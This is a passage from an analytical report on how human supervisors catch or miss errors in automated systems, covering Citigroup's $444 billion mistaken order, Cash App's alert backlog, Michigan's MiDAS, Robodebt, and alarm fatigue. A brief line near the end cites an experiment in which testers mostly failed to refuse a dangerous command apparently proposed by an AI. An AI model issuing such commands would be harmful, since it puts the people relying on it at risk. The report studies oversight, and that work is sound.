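
Staff at Knight failed to stop a software malfunction, while software at Citigroup's London business stopped most of an error made by a person.

On 2 May 2022, a UK bank holiday, a trader who wanted to sell $58 million of European shares typed 58 million into the box for units of a share index instead of the one for dollars. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the order came to $444 billion, spread across 349 stocks.

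*Final Notice* (2024), from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, explains why the trader did not notice the error. The field the trader used to check the order normally showed the number of units multiplied by the price. A price feed was down, so the software used −1 as the price and displayed −58,000,000, which looked like the figure the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

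Citigroup's order system had two kinds of limit. A *hard block* stopped an order and the trader could not override it, while a *soft block* only produced a warning that the trader could dismiss.

The order triggered 711 warnings of both kinds, all listed in one pop-up window that showed 18 lines at a time. The trader could click "Cancel all" or "Override soft warnings", and chose to override without scrolling down. One of the soft warnings concerned a $100 million limit on the whole basket. Because of the missing price feed, it showed only that the system could not find the basket's value. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, Britain's other main bank regulator, this warning was at the bottom of the list. A final window showed a total of about $196 billion for the remaining orders, and the trader clicked "OK".

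Citigroup's traders may have developed alert fatigue and learned to dismiss the pop-up, though the evidence does not prove it. After a smaller incident in November 2020, a trader said the pop-up appeared frequently because of problems with market data and price limits. Citigroup's auditors also found that year that nobody monitored whether traders were right to override soft limits.

Reading all 711 warnings at one second each would have taken almost 12 minutes, so the list was a poor way to tell a trader that an order was too large. A single line comparing the total with the desk's usual orders would have been easier to act on. Even that might have failed, since the trader also clicked through the window showing $196 billion.

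The limits that the trader could not override, and the automatic suspensions later on, stopped most of the order.

| What happened to the orders | Number | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks cancelled them | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading software rejected them because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended them after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
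| They stayed active until the trader cancelled them | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The hard blocks applied to each stock separately. Since the value limit was $2 billion per stock, a basket of 349 stocks could have reached almost $698 billion without exceeding it. Since 2013, Citigroup's New York desk had also had a hard block on the value of a whole basket, which stood at $4 billion in 2022, but the London desk had none. The FCA concluded that such a block would have cancelled the entire basket, and Citigroup added one 11 days after the incident.

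The trading algorithm was designed to spread the sales over the day, so most of the order had not been sold when the trader cancelled it. By then, the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares, 24 times the intended amount. An index of European shares fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

### Alerts on the wrong desk

Two teams at Citigroup were supposed to spot trouble while orders were running, but neither alerted the trader.

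The team that normally monitored these orders was on scheduled leave. Eight minutes before the order went through, monitoring had passed to a desk that mainly watched client orders. Within six seconds, 284 alerts about unusually large orders appeared on the monitoring screen, and nobody on the desk escalated them. The staff were busy with clients asking why the market was falling. They called other trading desks and checked the newswires for the cause, which was visible on their own system. The FCA also found that the usual team was understaffed, with one post vacant for a year.

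The other team used a system that filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. It emailed the first desk at 9:31, 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. When nobody replied, it followed up four hours later.

Filtering alerts can help people who receive too many, as in the benefits office example. But this filter made one enormous order look like eight small problems. Combining the 234 alerts into one message, with their total value, would have left less to read without hiding the size of the order.

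The trader found the mistake at 9:07, while using another system to check that a junior colleague had booked a trade correctly. The trader expected a positive position of just over $1 billion, but it was minus $800 million and falling quickly. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the order at 9:10:30. The position on this screen came from completed trades, so it did not repeat the number the trader had typed in. The trader also knew roughly what the position should be, which someone watching another desk's alerts might not.

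Citigroup had seen similar weaknesses before. In May 2018 the desk that watched clients' orders dealt with alerts one after another, because the software did not rank them by size. The desk noticed too late that an exchange had rejected one side of a large trade, and the firm lost $2.7 million. In May 2021 a fault produced more than a million orders for a single stock. The same fault disabled the control that would have alerted Citigroup's monitors, and the exchange spotted the problem instead. Bainbridge had raised this difficulty in 1983, asking who would notice when an alarm system failed.

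### Setting and changing the limits

Financial regulators require firms to control and monitor trading, but do not expect a person to approve every order. The American market access rule requires brokers to have controls that prevent mistaken orders and orders above pre-set credit or capital limits. Brokers must review these controls regularly, and their chief executives must certify them every year. British rules require firms to apply price, value and volume limits before orders go out, monitor trading live, and have enough trained staff. Firms must also have "kill functionality", a way to cancel all unexecuted orders at once.

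People still have to choose the limits, and a sensible choice can become outdated. One of Citigroup's controls suspended trading in a stock if its price moved too far after an order arrived. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, Citigroup raised the threshold from 5% to 15%. Nobody reviewed it until after the May 2022 incident, in which the control suspended only eight of the 284 orders. In Sheridan's terms, staff gave the system a new instruction but did not revisit the planning behind it.

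Traders may be able to change the limits that restrain them. The Prudential Regulation Authority found that traders using another Citigroup system had changed a limit on trade size about 985 times between January 2020 and February 2021 without the approval required by the firm's rules. They raised it 31 times. The traders did not know that they needed approval.

Stricter limits also have drawbacks. The incident in November 2020 began when a software update applied a price limit meant for clients' orders to Citigroup's own trades. This slowed the sale of a $12.5 million basket and caused a minor loss. If a firm often blocks legitimate orders, its traders will press for looser limits or look for ways round them.

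### Block's 169,000 waiting alerts

Investigators of suspicious payments have more time than traders, but their alerts can pile up. The American company Block runs Cash App, which lets people send money to one another and buy Bitcoin. When its software flags a transaction, an analyst must decide whether to recommend filing a suspicious activity report with the authorities. Block's procedures allowed 60 days for that decision.

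The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Consent Order* (2025) describes how Block's backlog of alerts grew from about 18,000 in 2018 to more than 169,000 by 2020. Block had not predicted how many more alerts its growing customer base would generate, or how many more staff it would need to handle them. It had also introduced new monitoring tools, which produced more alerts. This is the capacity condition from the benefits office example on a much larger scale. If the backlog took two years to grow, Block was receiving about 200 more alerts a day than its staff cleared. At an assumed half-hour each, clearing 169,000 alerts would take 50 people about a year, not counting new ones.

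The regulator also found that between February 2021 and September 2022, an average of 129 days passed between an alert and the report, including 70 days before an investigation started. Some reports came more than a year after the alert. Meanwhile, suspicious customers could keep using the app.

The regulator also found that some of Block's rules raised too few alerts. With data from one of its two suppliers, Block's system raised no alert about a Bitcoin transaction until more than 1% of the recipient's wallet had links to terrorism, and it did not block the transaction automatically until the share passed 10%. The regulator objected that any payment to terrorism-connected wallets is illegal and that Block had no risk analysis to justify the thresholds. More alerts would have lengthened a queue that Block already could not keep up with. Blocking automatically at a lower threshold would have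 spared investigators some urgent decisions but risked stopping legitimate payments.

Reviewing alerts one at a time can also hide a pattern. One of Block's suspicious activity reports covered 91 people with 16,811 accounts, who had made 19,518 transactions worth $1.6 million. The average was about $82 per transaction, with barely more than one transaction per account, so an investigator who opened a single account would have seen almost nothing unusual.

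Block agreed to pay a $40 million penalty in April 2025 (Axios, *Block settles with New York for $40 million over compliance failures*, 2025). The company told Claims Journal (2025) that the matter mainly concerned Cash App's "past compliance program".

The New York State Department of Financial Services does not say what share of Block's alerts were false alarms, and the harm depends heavily on that share. If 1% of the 169,000 alerts in the backlog pointed to real crime, about 1,700 cases were waiting, compared with about 17,000 if 10% did. Nobody could work out the share from the backlog itself, because its alerts had not been reviewed.

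Even if a bank reviews every alert, its false-alarm rate depends on what counts as a true alert. Suppose that 1,000 alerts lead to 100 investigations, 40 reports and two convictions. The false-alarm rate is 90%, 96% or 99.8%, depending on which of these outcomes the bank uses. None of these rates is quite right, because an investigator may wrongly close an alert about a real crime, and a report that leads to no conviction may still help the police. A bank that quotes a false-alarm rate should define it and re-check a random sample of the alerts its investigators closed.

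### Evidence from enforcement cases

Regulators can obtain emails, system logs and the exact wording of warnings, so their accounts of how oversight failed are far more detailed than most research on people at work. Regulators can show, for example, that a particular message arrived and nobody acted on it. But enforcement cases record failures, so nobody can calculate from them how many errors supervisors usually catch. The account of Citigroup's mistaken basket on 2 May 2022 would look much the same if the pop-up had led traders to cancel 99 earlier mistaken baskets.

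There are also few cases to compare. The SEC (2013) called its action against Knight its first under the market access rule. The Citigroup case was the first the Prudential Regulation Authority brought under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the barristers' chambers of a lawyer who advised the regulator. The findings come from settlements, in which a firm may accept an account it would have disputed in court. Knight settled without admitting or denying most of the findings, and Citigroup received a 30% discount on its fines for settling early.

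A hard block at $4 billion would have stopped a basket worth $444 billion, because it would not have depended on anyone's attention. It is much less certain that a Knight employee who read "Power Peg disabled" at 8:05 would have understood it and fixed the server by 9:30.

### AI agents at banks

Banks are beginning to use AI agents that can answer customers, assemble documents and take actions in the bank's systems. Some actions, such as trades, take effect at once, while others, such as filing a suspicious activity report, can wait for a person to review them.

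In The Business Times article *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, cites figures from the consulting firm McKinsey on one AI agent for banking customer service. Human oversight made up 70 to 75% of the agent's variable running costs, compared with 20 to 25% for tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge for their models.

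Pan's column does not explain how McKinsey calculated the figure or how much reviewing the staff did. The figure covers a single agent and leaves out fixed costs, such as building the system. Oversight may also make up a high share of the cost only because the software is cheap. If the tokens for a conversation cost 10 cents and a person's time costs 30 cents, oversight is 75% of the total, but the bank may still spend much less than it did when staff handled the whole conversation.

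The figure does show why a bank would want to cut back on review. If oversight is 72% of the running cost and tokens are 23%, halving the price of tokens saves about 12%, while halving review saves 36%. As in the benefits office, much of the harm from missed errors may fall on people outside the bank.

Pan recommends keeping human judgement for cases such as a suspected fraud, a rejected loan or a large transfer to a new recipient. An agent that assembles documents under tight permissions may not need approval for each step. The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, takes a similar position in its guidelines on AI risk, which Pan summarises as urging financial institutions to match their controls to their risk exposure and to the scale and nature of their AI use. The authority's framework for AI agents, Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime,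 gives more detailed guidance on how to authorise and record an agent's actions and when to escalate them to a person.

Pan also wants banks to collect evidence on where human checks catch serious problems, change what the agent does, or only add delay. Even if people rarely intervene at a check, a bank may still need it for audit or accountability.

Changing an agent's permissions as conditions change may be harder. Pan asked a senior leader at a global bank whether this could be done in real time, and the leader said the question was difficult and needed further analysis. Citigroup had trouble with a much simpler adjustment, leaving a single percentage at its pandemic setting for two years.

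A rule that requires human approval only for large transfers can also miss large losses made up of many smaller payments. If an agent may send up to $10,000 to a new recipient without approval, a fault that makes it send 1,000 payments of $9,000 would move $9 million without any human review. Citigroup's limits on individual stocks had the same gap, and so would any check that looked at Cash App accounts one by one. To close it, a bank would need a hard limit on the total the agent can send in an hour, and someone on duty with the authority to switch the agent off.

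## Benefits, immigration and child welfare decisions

Officials at a public agency have less reason to look for wrongful fraud accusations than a bank has to look for overpayments. A bank loses money when it sends out too much, so it has a reason to pay for limits and monitoring. An agency that wrongly accuses someone of fraud may instead collect money from that person, who can't switch to another agency.

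### Michigan's fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan used software called MiDAS to look for fraud among people who had claimed unemployment benefits. *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), a decision by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit, describes how MiDAS worked according to former claimants who sued agency officials.

One formula spread a person's quarterly wages evenly over the 13 weeks of the quarter. Suppose a waiter earns $600 a week for six weeks, loses his job and claims benefits for the other seven. His $3,600 averages $277 a week, so the software counts $277 of unreported income in each of the seven weeks for which he truthfully reported none.

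The software then sent a questionnaire to claimants' online accounts and gave them ten days to reply. The questionnaire asked why they had believed they were entitled to benefits and offered answers such as "I needed the money", but did not tell them why the agency suspected them. If they didn't reply, the software recorded deliberate fraud. Many had stopped claiming years earlier and no longer checked their accounts. The penalty was four times the benefit, and many owed between $10,000 and $50,000.

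The court had to assume at that stage that these allegations were true. A later ruling, reproduced in FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, draws on evidence from both sides and also describes the software treating an unreturned questionnaire as fraud. But the four claimants still in the case had received notices of the fraud finding, with 30 days to protest, and the state took nothing from them until months or years later.

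Michigan eventually reviewed the fraud findings that people had not appealed. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) gives separate results for cases the software decided alone and cases it referred to an investigator.

| Who made the original finding | Cases reviewed | Share the state reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
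| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Review by investigators may not be the reason their cases had roughly half the error rate of the software's, because the agency did not assign cases to them at random. Its report doesn't explain how the software chose which cases to refer. An unanswered questionnaire was enough for an automatic finding, so the software's group probably includes many people who never knew about the accusation. The investigators may have received more cases in which the claimant had replied, or in which the evidence was stronger to begin with.

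The review also covered only people who had received a penalty, so it left out everyone whom an investigator had cleared at the time. The investigators' contribution therefore cannot be calculated from the published figures. They may have received accusations as weak as the software's own, with 85 wrong in every 100, and upheld all 15 correct ones. In that case, they must have cleared about 73 of the 85 innocent people for 44% of the remaining findings to be wrong. Or they may have cleared nobody and received better cases, of which 44% were wrong.

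In most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not meant to deceive anyone. The 85% is therefore the share of fraud findings that the state could not support. These errors are still serious, because the penalty is four times the benefit.

The Associated Press (2017) had earlier reported an even higher error rate, 93%, after the state had reviewed 22,427 of the automatic findings. If those cases are among the 40,195 and their results did not change, the state reversed only about 75% of the rest. A partial review can mislead if the cases reviewed first differ from those reviewed later.

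### Investigators with the same bad rule

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's interim report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), explains what went wrong in the cases that staff handled. By then, the agency had reviewed 14,454 of these cases and reversed 6,872.

| Reason for the reversal | Share of reversals |
|---|---|
| The agency had averaged wages over a quarter | 72% |
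| The agency contacted the claimant and learned something new | 15% |
| Information had arrived after the original decision | 7.5% |
| There had been no overpayment | 5% |
| An appeal body had returned the case | 0.5% |

Most of these errors came from the averaging method, not from inattention. An investigator who carefully checked the waiter's file would have divided $3,600 by 13, got $277 and confirmed the fraud. The federal Department of Labor later disallowed the method. Excluding the averaging cases, the state reversed 1,924 of the remaining 9,506, or about 20%. Some people in the averaging cases may still have been working while they claimed benefits, because the agency reversed these findings unless an employer supplied weekly figures, and employers often didn't.

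The 15% is more encouraging for human review, since it represents about 1,000 people whose accusations did not hold up once a person examined them. But the agency had given up much of its capacity for such review. According to Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges*, it laid off hundreds of fraud investigators when it introduced the software. It also failed to answer more than 90% of calls to its help line, according to the former claimants' complaint, which cites the state's auditor.

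The agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and left these decisions to trained staff. In the year to September 2016, administrative judges still reversed or changed 41% of the agency decisions that came before them. This figure is hard to compare with the others because it isn't limited to fraud, people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, and hearings often bring out new facts.

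### Robodebt

Australia made a similar averaging error in Robodebt, a scheme that looked for overpaid welfare benefits from 2015 to 2019. A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), examined how the scheme began and why it continued. The following account comes from the commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

The Department of Human Services had compared benefit claims with tax records for years. A mismatch was only a reason to investigate. Staff picked about 20,000 files a year in which an overpayment seemed most likely, reviewed each one and contacted the recipient. If that did not explain the mismatch, they asked the employer for exact pay dates. They averaged income in limited circumstances, often with the recipient's agreement that the average matched what they had earned.

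Under Robodebt, the department sent people the income figure from their tax records and asked them to confirm or correct it online. If they did not respond or could not disprove the figure, the software averaged it over the period the employer had given, often a whole year. It then calculated a debt for each fortnight in which the average was too high. The law based benefits on what people actually earned each fortnight, so averaging could not prove that anyone owed money.

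The department planned to pursue 866,857 mismatches from three financial years. Staff had previously reviewed 20,000 a year, and at that rate the work would have taken about 43 years. After the full launch in September 2016, the department sent 20,000 notices a week. Staff capacity no longer limited the number of cases because staff spent almost no time on each one.

The work shifted to recipients. If 20,000 people each spent five hours looking for old payslips and dealing with the website, they would have spent 100,000 hours on one week's notices. That is a week's work for about 2,700 full-time staff, and none of it would appear in the department's budget.

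This work was also hard for recipients to do. The notices covered earnings from up to five years earlier, but the department's website told people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had closed. The department left the compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would respond online, and the debt notices did not explain the calculation. Some people confirmed their annual income because it was correct, but nobody had warned them that the software would then average it and charge them.

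Staff had previously concentrated on the strongest cases, and the commission thought these had probably already yielded most of the money. Extending the search to weaker cases was like loosening the flagging rules in the invented benefits office, except that nobody checked the extra flags. By late January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

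As in Michigan, the software counted a failure to reply as a reason to find against someone. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of recipients had made contact. Many of the others had moved or no longer used the account the department wrote to, which had nothing to do with whether they owed money. In signal detection theory, evidence that is about as likely for an innocent person as for someone with a debt is almost useless for telling the two apart.

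Bringing staff back would not have been enough. In the manual version the department ran in 2015, employees still relied on the tax figure if nobody replied, so they would have reached the same wrong result for the waiter as the software did. The department later had to hire large numbers of temporary workers anyway, because so many people needed help with the website.

### Four years of unused corrections

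Some recipients appealed, and tribunal members set their debts aside because an average was not evidence of what someone had earned in a given fortnight. That reasoning applied to the whole scheme, but the department corrected only the individual case and continued averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, which made them easier to ignore.

In Sheridan's scheme, learning from interventions should lead to better planning. Here, officials had the information they needed but did not act on it until two court cases and advice from the government's most senior legal adviser led them to stop in November 2019. The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts of A$1.751 billion. It had expected the wider package of measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

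The commission's recommendations included consulting frontline staff when designing new programmes, giving them better ways to report problems, and bringing important tribunal decisions to senior officials' attention. These changes might have exposed the fault sooner, but a lack of information was probably not the main obstacle. Lawyers at a separate department, Social Services, had warned about averaging in 2014, and newspapers were widely reporting wrong debts by January 2017. A caseworker who reports an error can achieve little if her managers have already decided to defend the rule.

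### Families flagged without a reason

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority used a risk model to choose applications for staff to review, and wrongly treated thousands of families as fraudsters. Staff who reviewed a flagged family were not told why the model had given it a high score.

A reviewer who sees an unexplained flag may become suspicious without knowing what to check. In an invented example, a family's file contains 20 documents, and each has a 5% chance of a harmless flaw, such as a missing signature or a mistyped date. About 64% of honest files would then contain at least one flaw. A reviewer who knows only that the family is high-risk may assume the flaw explains the flag. If she knew that the model had flagged a sudden rise in childcare hours, she could check the hours with the nursery and close the case.

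The Dutch authorities made reviewers' mistakes much more harmful by demanding the whole allowance back over small paperwork errors. A more lenient rule would have limited the damage even if reviewers had made just as many mistakes.

A reviewer can check a stated reason against the file, but can only trust or distrust a score given without one. A reviewer who sees only the score also cannot tell whether the model relied on something improper, and so cannot question it. The Dutch model, for example, used nationality as a risk factor. Reasons do not guarantee better decisions, however. The green ticks in the web-agent experiment were also reasons of a sort, and they drew attention away from the error.

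### The effort of disagreeing

In 2014 Poland introduced software that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could receive. Job centre clerks questioned applicants and entered their answers. The clerks could change the resulting profile but rarely did.

The profiles may usually have been acceptable, or clerks may have been too busy to challenge them. A count of changes can't distinguish between these explanations. It would also miss cases where a clerk saw that a truthful answer would lead to the wrong profile and entered a different answer. This unrecorded override is worse for the office than an open disagreement because nobody can learn from it.

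Some Australian aged care assessors may face a similar temptation. According to an opinion column in The New Daily (2026), an assessor assesses a person's needs and enters the information, but a program calculates the support package and she cannot override it. If so, an assessor who believes a result is wrong can influence it only by changing what she enters.

The UK Home Office uses a tool to recommend which immigration cases officials should prioritise. As in the recruiting team described earlier, officials reportedly have to explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. Suppose reading a case takes six minutes and writing an explanation takes another six. In a six-hour day, an official who accepts every recommendation finishes 60 cases, while one who rejects three in ten finishes about 46. If managers judge officials by the number of cases they close, the official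 who rejects more recommendations will seem less productive.

There is a good argument for requiring officials to explain why they reject a recommendation, because the explanations show where the tool goes wrong and having to write them discourages officials from rejecting recommendations on a whim. It is not known how much this extra work affects decisions at the Home Office.

### Screeners who noticed wrong scores

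Some of the best evidence that people can resist bad advice from software comes from child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call screeners there decide whether the county should investigate reports that a child may be at risk. Software gives them a risk score based on public records about the family. For a time, a technical fault made some of these scores wrong.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores screeners saw with the scores the software should have shown. Screeners were more likely to go against a score when it was wrong. They did not know about the fault, so they must have been responding to something else in the case.

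The most likely explanation is that the screeners had other information. They had heard or read what the caller reported, such as a child left alone overnight, and the score did not include this. They could also look up the family's records. If the score was low but the caller described serious injuries and the records showed earlier investigations, they had good reason to doubt the score.

The Michigan investigators who relied on averaged wages had no such independent check. A caseworker in the invented office who read the cleaner's file wouldn't have one either, because she and the software both rely on the payroll record, which contains the wrong hours. Phoning the cleaner would give her information the software lacks.

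The fault also makes this study more convincing than a simple count of overrides, because the county had both the wrong score and the right one for the same family. However, "wrong" here means only that the score differed from what the model should have calculated. The correct score could still be a poor guide to a particular child's safety, so the study does not prove that the screeners' decisions were better for children. The screeners were more likely to reject wrong scores, but they did not catch all of them, so the county could not have relied on them to discover the fault.

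The Allegheny study covered decisions about individual children, made by screeners whose job was to judge the report itself. A caseworker who clears hundreds of overtime flags has less reason to form her own opinion before looking at the software's. She might do as well as the screeners if her office gave her the same access to outside information, but the study does not show whether she would.

### Officials who follow advice selectively

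People may also accept or reject advice for bad reasons. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands that tested this. Participants received a prediction about a person, and the researchers varied whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert.

Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert, which is evidence against the idea that people defer to software simply because it is software. They may still have deferred too much to both, since an official who accepted every wrong prediction from either source would also follow both equally.

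In one experiment, participants were more likely to follow a negative prediction when it matched a stereotype about the person's ethnic group. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this *selective adherence*. The pattern did not depend on whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert, and it did not appear in a later experiment with civil servants. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the childcare benefits scandal, which had recently dominated Dutch news, had made officials more alert to discrimination.

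That explanation is plausible, but civil servants may also differ from the general public in training, or may be more careful when they know researchers are studying them. If publicity made the difference, its effect might fade as people forget the scandal. An office would have to look at real decisions over several years to find out.

With selective adherence, an acceptable average override rate can hide unfair treatment. Suppose software wrongly recommends refusing 100 applicants from each of two groups. If caseworkers overturn 60 refusals in one group and 20 in the other, the overall override rate is 40%, but applicants in the second group are twice as likely to be left with a wrong refusal. To detect this, an office would have to know which refusals were wrong and compare how often caseworkers corrected similar cases in each group.

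### An assumed reviewer in food assistance

Agencies that plan to add human review have to estimate how well it will work, usually before they have any data. Chohlas-Wood's simulation of checks on American food assistance, described earlier, assumes that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors flagged, but also tests a higher and a lower rate. At the start of the simulation, 27 jurisdictions (26 states and the District of Columbia) have error rates at or above the federal penalty threshold. The table shows how many of them each approach brings below the threshold.

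| Share of flagged errors that reviewers correct | AI flags alone | AI flags and risk scores |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 17 | 24 |
| 80% | 19 | 26 |
| 100% | 21 | 27 |

The results change only moderately within the simulated range, but reviewers could correct fewer than 60% of flagged errors, the lowest rate simulated. People checking a web agent's work caught 54% of its errors, and only 13.6% of Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command. If AI detects 80% of the errors visible in a file, an 80% correction rate removes 64% of them, a 54% rate removes 43%, and a 13.6% rate removes 11%. These two experiments don't predict correction rates in food assistance, where a flag points an experienced reviewer to a particular discrepancy.

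The assumption about reviews without flags affects the results more. In the main simulation, a reviewer who checks an ordinary part of a case, such as earned income, takes ten minutes and has a 50% chance of correcting the errors there. If that chance is 80%, using risk scores alone costs 2.8 times as much as combining them with AI flags, instead of about seven times, and all 27 jurisdictions get below the threshold with either approach. Much of the apparent advantage of AI flags therefore depends on assuming that checks without them fail half the time.

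In the combined approach, a wrongly dismissed flag also does more harm than a missing one. Once a reviewer has dealt with the flags in a case, nobody searches it again, so any error she wrongly dismissed will remain. If the AI raises no flag, an ordinary check may still find the error later. An office using this approach would have to watch closely how quickly its reviewers clear flags.

The correction rate also stays the same no matter how many flags a reviewer has already seen, and four out of five flags identify real errors in every version. In Michigan, the state upheld only 15% of the findings that MiDAS had made alone. If a food assistance tool's flags were right that rarely, reviewers would see more than five false alarms for each real error, instead of one false alarm for every four real errors. They probably wouldn't still correct 80% of the errors.

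Chohlas-Wood recommends comparing AI flags with human assessments, then running pilots that measure how accurately and quickly reviewers resolve flags in their normal work. The pilots should also count requests for extra documents, because a wrong flag could mean a family has to find payslips before it receives food assistance.

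## Changes that help supervisors catch more errors

An agency that tests its reviewers may find that they dismiss a third of the real errors in their queue. Hiring more reviewers would help, but the agency can also change which cases reviewers see, when they see them and what else their job includes. Researchers have tried several of these changes, though often in hospitals or with students. Many of the hospital studies counted alarms instead of missed emergencies.

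### Fewer and better alarms

Small changes to alarm settings can remove needless alarms, which should give nurses more time for the remaining ones and more reason to believe them. The intensive care unit in *Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates* had lowered its alarm limit for blood oxygen from 90% to 88% and extended the delay before the alarm sounded from 10 seconds to 15, so that brief or shallow dips no longer set it off. Nurses can also set limits to suit each patient.

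Ferreira, Carrajola and Catalão (2026), in *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, reviewed nine studies of such measures. In one, staff adjusted the limits for heart rate and breathing by about 15%, and needless alarms fell by up to 43%. In another, the total number of alarms rose after staff tailored the limits. Such a rise can be appropriate, because a nurse may tighten the limits for a patient who is getting worse. Ferreira and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis that found only a small overall effect on the number of alarms, and they note that researchers rarely measured patient outcomes.

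Cutting needless alarms by 43% would still leave most alarms needless. In the children's intensive care unit described earlier, 12.9% of alarms about patients' conditions needed action. Of 1,000 such alarms, 871 would be needless, and a 43% cut would leave about 496 of those. The share that needed action would rise to about 21%, so a nurse would still answer about four needless alarms for each useful one.

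Training has had mixed results. In an Iranian hospital, the share of effective responses to alarms rose from 38.9% to 46.9% after nurses attended a four-hour workshop on managing alarms, according to *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*. The researchers watched 60 nurses for 100 hours before the workshop and 100 hours after, but a simple before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes. Sowan, Gomez and colleagues (2016), in *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient*, concluded that new default settings and standard training were not enough to reduce alarm fatigue in their unit. *Improving nurses’ alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder* reports better results from structured training plus a visible prompt at the bedside. Nurses responded faster, adjusted more settings to the patient and scored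 better on alarm fatigue.

In *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units*, Ong, Vidanes and colleagues (2026) found no proof that combining these measures works better than using a single one. They also describe a German programme that made intensive care units slightly quieter, but the benefit had shrunk by follow-up. A hospital that counts its alarms only in the month after a change may therefore overestimate the lasting gain.

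Staff also need to check what they lose when they remove alarms. In *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* (2021), McCauley, Schroeder and colleagues aimed to halve the rate of one type of oxygen alarm, which started at 14 per patient per hour. They also tracked how long the babies' oxygen levels stayed in the target range.

### A trial of removing alarms

Some Australian hospitals use pressure pads on beds and chairs to sound an alarm when a patient at risk of falling gets up. *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment* (Pu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that these alarms account for about 11% of Australian hospitals' spending on preventing falls, and that 52% of activations are false. A nurse who isn't in the room takes 65 seconds on average to respond, and the patient may have fallen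 by then.

Pu and colleagues ran a randomised trial on 18 wards in Melbourne. Each ward began with its usual alarms and switched, on a randomly chosen date, to a randomly chosen policy of using fewer alarms or none. Beforehand, a committee of managers and clinicians decided that the alarms would have to prevent at least two falls per 1,000 bed days to justify their cost, or about 18 falls a year on a full 25-bed ward.

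With fewer alarms, the estimated rate of falls was 0.22 per 1,000 bed days higher than with the usual number. The results narrowly ruled out an increase of 2 or more. With no alarms, the estimated rate was 0.90 higher, and the true increase could have been as much as 3.68. Neither increase was statistically significant. The trial therefore gives cautious support for using fewer alarms, but it does not show whether a ward can safely use none.

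Staff could still use an alarm if they thought a patient needed one, and many did. Wards that were supposed to have no alarms had none in only 29 of 45 monthly counts. Patients on those wards reported that alarms disturbed their sleep less, but they were also less likely to have a call bell within reach, which could itself have affected falls.

An office could borrow the design. It would first decide how many extra missed errors it would accept, then switch off one type of flag for half its teams, chosen at random. It would then need to check a sample of claims from both halves thoroughly, because the switched-off flags could no longer reveal errors.

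### Planting known errors

Airport security staff look for guns and bombs that almost never appear in passengers' bags. Many airports therefore use *threat image projection*, in which software adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon to the image of a real bag. A screener who spots it learns at once that it was a test. Planted images make threats less rare, give screeners feedback and show the airport how many they detect. At many airports, screeners who fall below a minimum detection rate must retrain and pass a test before they return, according to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*

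Planted targets can improve detection of real ones. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to search displays of similar letters for a T or an O. In one experiment, 32 students found 68.0% of the targets in an ordinary session and 75.6% in a session with planted targets, without raising significantly more false alarms. Eye tracking showed that they looked at about as many letters as in the ordinary session but were less likely to miss the target altogether, because they looked earlier at letters that resembled the planted ones.

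An earlier experiment in the series confirmed a limit that this explanation implies. When every planted display contained the same target, people got better at finding that target but not the other. If the benefits office planted only claims showing two months' wages in one month, its caseworkers might catch more mistakes like the porter's but no more of any other kind. To avoid this, an office would have to plant many types of error, including types its rules don't flag.

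The students also saw far more planted cases than would be practical in an office. In the eye-tracking experiment, 50 of the 200 displays in the planted session were tests. To match that share, the office would have to add 192 planted claims to its 575 flags. The reviewers' 24 hours would then allow 1.9 minutes per claim instead of 2.5, and by the search formula used earlier, detection would fall from 70% to about 60%. That loss of about 10 percentage points is bigger than the 7.6-point gain in the experiment. Planting fewer claims would take less of the reviewers' time but might not make them more alert, so measurement is the better reason for an office to plant errors.

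Becker and colleagues also list remedies that failed to solve the problem of people missing rare targets. Making people wait before they answered did not eliminate the problem, and showing them which parts of the display they had not looked at did not help. An office that locks the "confirm" button for ten seconds may therefore delay supervisors without making them check more carefully.

### What 14 out of 20 can show

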